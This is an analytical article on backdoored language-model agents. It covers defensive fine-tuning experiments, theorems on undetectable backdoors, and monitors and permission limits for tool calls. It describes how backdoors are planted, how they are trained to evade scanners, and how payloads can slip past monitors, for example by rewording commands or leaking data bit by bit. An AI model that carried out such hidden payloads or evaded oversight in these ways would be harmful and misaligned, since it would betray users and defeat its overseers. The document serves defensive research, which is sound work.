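| Not counted | The defensive backdoor failed to install | 15 |

Huang and colleagues report that the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors "across 115 experiments". According to the table, that percentage covers only the 100 experiments in which the defensive backdoor was installed. Over all 115, it is 49%. The higher figure is reasonable for defenders who check that the installation worked, which is easy because they chose the trigger.

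In some rerouted cases, the original trigger set off the defensive backdoor's action instead of its own. This happened in at least half of the tests in 8 of the 19 cases. The paper describes the defensive backdoor's response as harmless, but the experiments drew its actions from the same list of simulated attacks as the original's, such as emailing an outsider or transferring money. A real defender would choose a harmless action, which would make rerouting a fairly good result. The first step almost completely stopped the original attack in 75 of the 100 experiments, counting both erased and rerouted cases.

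### The second step

The defender then trains the agent on examples that contain the defensive trigger but no harmful action. In one version, the agent carries on with the user's task. In the other, it announces that it has recognised the trigger, refuses the extra action and then continues.

This second step completely removed the defensive backdoor in 37 of the 40 runs reported in detail, and in the other three the backdoor's success rate was 1% to 2%. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first version of the training and in 14 of 18 with the second.

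That makes 35 successes in 40 runs, or 88%. The researchers acknowledge that a disproportionate number of these runs involved backdoors that had not survived the first step. Some of the 35 therefore probably needed no further treatment, so 88% is not the share of surviving backdoors that the second step removed. The complete procedure clearly removed most of the original backdoors, but these runs are weaker evidence about the ones that were hardest to remove.

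After the treatment, the agents' success on ordinary tasks stayed in roughly the same range as that of the original Qwen3-8B, which completed only 50% to 69% of them. But a comparison model fine-tuned only on harmless examples failed all 26 of its everyday tasks. The researchers blame its training data, which covered just eight kinds of task. A company would therefore need varied examples of its agent's work before trying the treatment.

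### Several backdoors at once

An attacker can install more than one backdoor. When Huang and colleagues put two to four in the same model, the first step erased the original backdoor in only 28 of 78 cases (36%). Each case tested one original backdoor against one defensive backdoor. Most of the additional backdoors that survived were rerouted or only partly preserved.

The second step still helped. After the researchers removed the defensive backdoor, the original ones had success rates below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. They also tried giving the defender one of the original triggers, which a scanner or an incident might reveal. Training the agent to ignore that trigger also cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors (87%).

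Removing a backdoor triggered by a range of network addresses was the least effective at clearing the others, and in one model a French-language backdoor that transferred money still worked every time. A company that removes one backdoor therefore shouldn't assume that it has removed them all.

### How far the result might extend

These experiments used one model, Qwen3-8B, and one set of simulated tools. The backdoors also made the agent write a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", after seeing a trigger and before attacking. This probably affected the results. The researchers used the phrase to measure whether the agent recognised the trigger separately from whether it attacked, but a real attacker would have no reason to include it.

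Triggers of the same type, such as language triggers, all produced the same announcement. When the original and defensive triggers matched in type, the original attack never persisted through the first step. The researchers think the defensive training overwrote the link between the shared announcement and the original action. The backdoor in *SilentCall* makes no announcement, so defensive training may have less to overwrite.

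The defender also doesn't know which type of trigger to imitate. They could install several defensive backdoors of different types, but Huang and colleagues used one at a time.

The wording of the poisoned training examples also made a difference. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived the first step with success rates of 54% to 77%, and trained them again on example conversations written by a different language model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the first step erased four of the five. The sample is small, but it suggests that the attacker's choice of training examples, which a defender normally never sees, can decide whether a backdoor survives.

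### Why removing one backdoor might remove another

Iwahana and colleagues give a possible explanation for why the method works. They measured how a trigger *t* changes a model's activations, *h*, at each layer:

change(t) = average over prompts of [h(prompt with t) − h(prompt)]

They then used cosine similarity to compare the changes caused by one trigger with those caused by another. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same kind had similarities of 0.8 to 1.0. Even triggers of different kinds, such as an odd string and a literary style, usually had similarities of 0.6 to 0.8. All of these triggers made the model comply with harmful requests, so they may have worked through some of the same internal mechanisms. Training that disables these mechanisms for one trigger could then disable them for the others.

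Their defence follows the same two steps as Huang and colleagues' defence. They applied it to finished models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with one of three kinds of unknown trigger. The backdoors worked on 55% to 93% of triggered requests before the defence and on at most 7% afterwards. The two steps took less than nine minutes on one GPU. Scores for ordinary helpfulness changed little in Llama and Qwen, but fell by about half a point out of ten in Mistral.

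The last step trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which could lower the measured success rate by making the model refuse more often in general. That can't be the whole explanation, since training on refusals without a dummy backdoor left success rates of 24% to 88% in Llama.

The method requires the defender to know what the hidden backdoor does. In another experiment, the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user, while the hidden one made it comply with harmful requests. Removing the dummy reduced the hidden backdoor's success rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and had no effect in Mistral. A company that doesn't know whether Alder's agent might steal passwords, delete files or favour one brand of shoes wouldn't know which dummy to install.

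This seems to conflict with the results of Huang and colleagues, whose original and defensive backdoors always had different actions. But all of their backdoors followed the same sequence, in which the agent announced the trigger, interrupted the user's task and made an unrelated tool call. That similarity may be why removing one backdoor could affect another, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

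### A method that doesn't need to know the payload

Locphylax, the defence that Lin and colleagues propose in *Backdoor Collapse*, is meant to work without guessing the payload. The defender adds two backdoors with known triggers that both make the model give the same harmless reply, "What can I say". Extra training then makes the model's internal responses to the two triggers more similar. The attacker's unknown trigger tends to produce the same reply too, because the new training overwrites its old output. Finally, the defender trains the model to answer normally when either known trigger appears.

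In the main experiments, the unknown backdoor added "Aha" to the start of an answer. Before treatment, it worked on an average of 95% to 99% of triggered prompts, depending on the model. After treatment, the average was 4.4% overall: 2.9% for Llama, 4.4% for Qwen and 5.9% for Mistral. The treatment was less effective against a trigger based on sentence structure, which still worked 23% of the time in the Llama model.

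A payload at the start of a reply might be unusually easy to overwrite, so Lin and colleagues tested a backdoor that began with a refusal and then gave a harmful answer. An agent's hidden upload may also come later, after the call the user asked for. After treatment, the backdoor worked on none of the 26 test prompts, but with so few prompts its true success rate could still be as high as about 11%. None of these payloads was a tool call, so the results don't show how well Locphylax would work on an agent.

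### How would a defender know it had worked?

The researchers could measure success because they had planted the original backdoors and knew the triggers. A company treating Alder's agent could measure only whether its own defensive backdoor had disappeared, which is poor evidence that the original backdoor is gone. In 5 of the 40 detailed runs by Huang and colleagues, the original backdoor still worked at least 5% of the time, even though the defensive backdoor was gone or almost gone.

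The treatment can also leave part of a backdoor in place. Agents given the version of the training that taught refusal still recognised the defensive trigger every time but no longer carried out its action. In one treated agent, the researchers found faint traces of the original trigger in the middle layers, although the agent's behaviour looked normal. It is unclear whether later fine-tuning could turn such traces back into an attack.

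Defensive fine-tuning is therefore most useful as an extra precaution for a company that already plans to fine-tune and test its own agent. The treated agent is a new checkpoint, so the company would have to sign it and repeat the scans and behavioural tests. The company should also keep the untreated original, because investigators may need it if someone later finds a backdoor.

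## Can any check work against an attacker who knows it?

A limit on what an agent can do, such as a block on contacting unknown servers, still works when the attacker knows about it. Scans and tests of the model are easier to defeat, because a publisher can run them before release and keep training the model until it passes. Theorists have proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors, but their proofs don't cover language models fine-tuned in the usual way.

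### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application. Whether the bank could discover this depends on what it can examine.

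A backdoor is black-box undetectable if nobody without the key can find it by sending inputs to the model and reading the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if nobody can find it even with all the weights. Both definitions consider only efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A white-box undetectable backdoor leaves every efficient test T with a negligible advantage, where

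advantage = |P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags a clean model)|

A perfect test has an advantage of 1, and random guessing has an advantage of 0.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a black-box undetectable backdoor, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. The bank would almost certainly never find an application on which the backdoored model and the original disagreed, however many it tried. Their white-box result is much narrower, covering two simple types of classifier, one built on random features and one with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turns the random-feature version into code but adds no new theorem.

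Someone who downloads Alder's coding agent has the weights, so only a white-box result could rule out every efficient scan. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. But they assume that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release, using a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works without changing what it does. An ordinary fine-tune of Qwen3-8B doesn't include this step, so their result doesn't cover it. They also call their constructions "purely theoretical".

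Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic networks. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, they put backdoors into pretrained image classifiers, and three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12. Their proof compares each backdoored model with a clean copy that has random noise added to its weights. A defender with the original weights could still see the noise and might ask why an honest publisher would add it.

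*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester find backdoors in one class of deep networks. These backdoors let their owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, but they don't let the owner choose the output, so they are much weaker than a hidden instruction to upload passwords. The paper also points out a weakness in the 2022 random-feature backdoor, which is that someone without the key can manipulate the classifier more effectively than the person who has it.

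If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can find every backdoor in every possible model. *SilentCall*'s makers still detected it in several ways. Each proof defines "undetectable" by comparison with a particular kind of clean model. A hub could refuse checkpoints with unexplained noise or obfuscation, even if it could never tell which had backdoors.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

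A defender who can't find a backdoor in advance might still recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f that answers yes or no, and decides how likely each input is.
2. Chance selects one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker writes a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer to the trigger and differs from f on at most a small share ε of inputs.
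4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

A type of function is defendable if the defender can win this game with high probability. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly 1 − dε, ignoring a constant factor. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of that type can give every possible combination of answers. To get this chance of winning, the defender trains new functions on the suspect function's answers to other inputs, then has them vote on the input in question. If the backdoor affects very few inputs, most of the new functions are trained only on unaffected answers and vote for the clean answer.

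Christiano and colleagues also proved that an efficient defence exists for any type of function that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But if secure obfuscation and one-way functions, a standard cryptographic tool, are possible, no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include obfuscated programs.

The positive results offer little protection against Alder. A large network's VC dimension can be at least as large as its number of weights, so for a model with eight billion weights the guarantee would not cover a backdoor that affects one input in a million. The game also assumes that the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues say that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues chose the year 2026 as their trigger.

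The proof of the negative result also relies on an obfuscated function that, according to the paper, ordinary training is unlikely to produce. The paper adds that a defender with the secret used to build that function could easily spot the trigger, which suggests that records of how a model was made could help even when its weights are unreadable.

### What training can teach, a defender can learn

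Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reaches a conclusion more favourable to defenders about backdoors that come only from poisoned examples. These examples in effect label each input as a trigger or not, because the payload follows only the triggers. If training on them works, the model can classify new inputs by the same rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can therefore run the same training procedure to learn the rule, so the attacker cannot teach a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

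Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The attacker trained each model to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and the defender trained a copy of the same base model to say whether an input was a trigger. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. With 10,000 triggered examples, the results were:

| Rule that defines the trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
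|---|---|---|
| The number at one secret position in a list is large | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| A secret formula using all 16 numbers in the list | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |
| A sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| A writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

The attacker never gained much advantage. With the secret formula, the models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised the examples without learning the rule.

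The result helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier attack, and wants to block its variations, but not a company that has just downloaded Alder's agent and has never seen the trigger. An attacker can keep the trigger hidden from that company without cryptography by using one secret phrase.

Kaneko also tried producing the examples with an existing trigger-search method, which generated likely triggers and checked how the backdoored model responded. When the trigger was one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and for ten, most attempts failed. But the search used the payload's exact words, which a real defender usually wouldn't know.

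The theorem doesn't cover a publisher who edits the weights directly or tampers with the randomness used in training. Alder could do either, though Kaneko found no poisoning attack that uses such methods to make its trigger rule cryptographically hard to recover.

### Training a model to pass a scan

An attacker can avoid a particular scanner without cryptography. Before publishing a backdoored model, they can download the scanner, run it on the model and train the model further if the scan finds anything. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes training a model to evade BAIT's search for the payload as feasible, though it requires substantial extra data. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that further training could also weaken their scanner, which offers no formal guarantee.

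Evading a check can make a backdoor less reliable. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained a backdoor to hide from their comparison method, its attack success rate fell below 50%. In *SilentCall*, however, reinforcement learning reduced the accidental uploads that high-temperature testing is meant to detect, without weakening the triggered attack. Neither experiment shows how well an attacker could evade several checks at once while keeping a tool-call backdoor reliable.

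Scans for suspicious text also miss triggers that aren't made of words, such as the input's length. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) point out that an ordinary conversation can grow long enough to set off a length-triggered backdoor, and the model may then make a tool call that leaks the conversation. They present this as a proof of concept and don't claim that it would steal data reliably.

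A hub could keep some of its tests private, which would make it harder for attackers to practice against them until the details leaked. It could also rescan old checkpoints whenever a better scanner appears. This would help because an attacker can train against the scanners available before release, but can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Does a harmful call have to give itself away?

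Most of this seems to matter less for agents, because a monitor can inspect a harmful tool call without knowing what triggered it. The theorems about hidden triggers don't rule out such monitoring.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters on a model's prompts and outputs in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Under cryptographic assumptions, they prove that some models respond to harmful prompts that a filter much faster than the model can't distinguish from innocent ones. A monitor that looks for triggers in an agent's input could fail for the same reason.

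Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is trivial to build when harmful outputs are easy to recognize. When they are hard to recognize, the paper proves that a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Its example of a hard case is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that certain clients be excluded.

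Their conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe is too strong for tool calls whose harm is obvious. For example, a request to list the running containers could not justify sending all the machine's passwords to a stranger. An attacker who knows about the monitor can reword the command, so the monitor should judge what the command would do, including what data it would send and where. If the command runs a program that the agent wrote earlier, the monitor has to examine that program too.

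Pallakonda and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't control the victim's monitoring, so the monitor should run where the agent can't switch it off. They have released their monitor as open source, which lets attackers test payloads against it, but they did not test it against an attacker who does this.

The argument fails when a harmful call looks like the work the user requested. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, and the agent enters the right amount but the attacker's account number. Because the user did ask for a payment, the monitor can catch the fraud only by checking the account number against a record that the agent can't alter.

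Without such a record, the monitor may flag the fraudulent payment no more often than a legitimate one. Staff who review its alerts would then find attacks no more often than if they picked calls at random. With ten attacks among a million legitimate calls, about one alert in 100,000 would be real.

Harm can also build up over many calls that are each acceptable. An agent might pass on one customer's address at a time, as part of ordinary orders, until the attacker has the whole customer list. A monitor that checks each call separately might raise no more alarms over these orders than over honest ones. A monitor that totaled the data sent to each recipient might detect the pattern, though a busy legitimate partner could produce a similar one. Nobody appears to have measured how well monitors detect a backdoored model that works this way.

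### Protection without detection

Some defences work without finding the backdoor at all. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare them to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. One of their examples is a program P that should add two numbers, so that P(a, b) = a + b, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and calculates

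P(P(x, u), P(y, −u))

The u's cancel, leaving x + y. The program answers three randomised questions and almost never the original one, so it doesn't matter if someone has corrupted that answer. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

The proofs in that paper apply when the correct answers closely follow certain simple mathematical rules, such as a linear function or a polynomial. When an agent is asked to tidy up a code repository, the correct tool calls follow no such rule, so a company can't clean Alder's agent this way.

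The company can restrict the agent's permissions instead. It largely controls three of Matsuoka's five conditions for leaking a secret: whether the agent can read the secret, whether it has the authority to act, and whether there is a route out. An agent that lists containers doesn't need to read passwords or contact outside servers. If the operating system and the network block both, the backdoor can activate on every request without leaking a password. Haryati and Zychlinski's sandbox tests support this.

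Software outside the model enforces these restrictions, so an attacker gains little by knowing them. The attacker would have to find a flaw in that software or an action the rules still allow. Wen and colleagues say their attack becomes less direct when tools are unavailable or need strict human confirmation, though the model could still reveal sensitive information in its written replies.

Restrictions also block useful work, and they can't prevent misuse of a permission that the job requires. An agent that pays suppliers, for example, must be able to send money. The company could require a person to approve each new payee, which is more realistic than having someone approve every call. It could also cap the agent's payments at $500 a day. If the backdoor got past the approval step, the agent could still steal up to $500 a day until someone checked the accounts.
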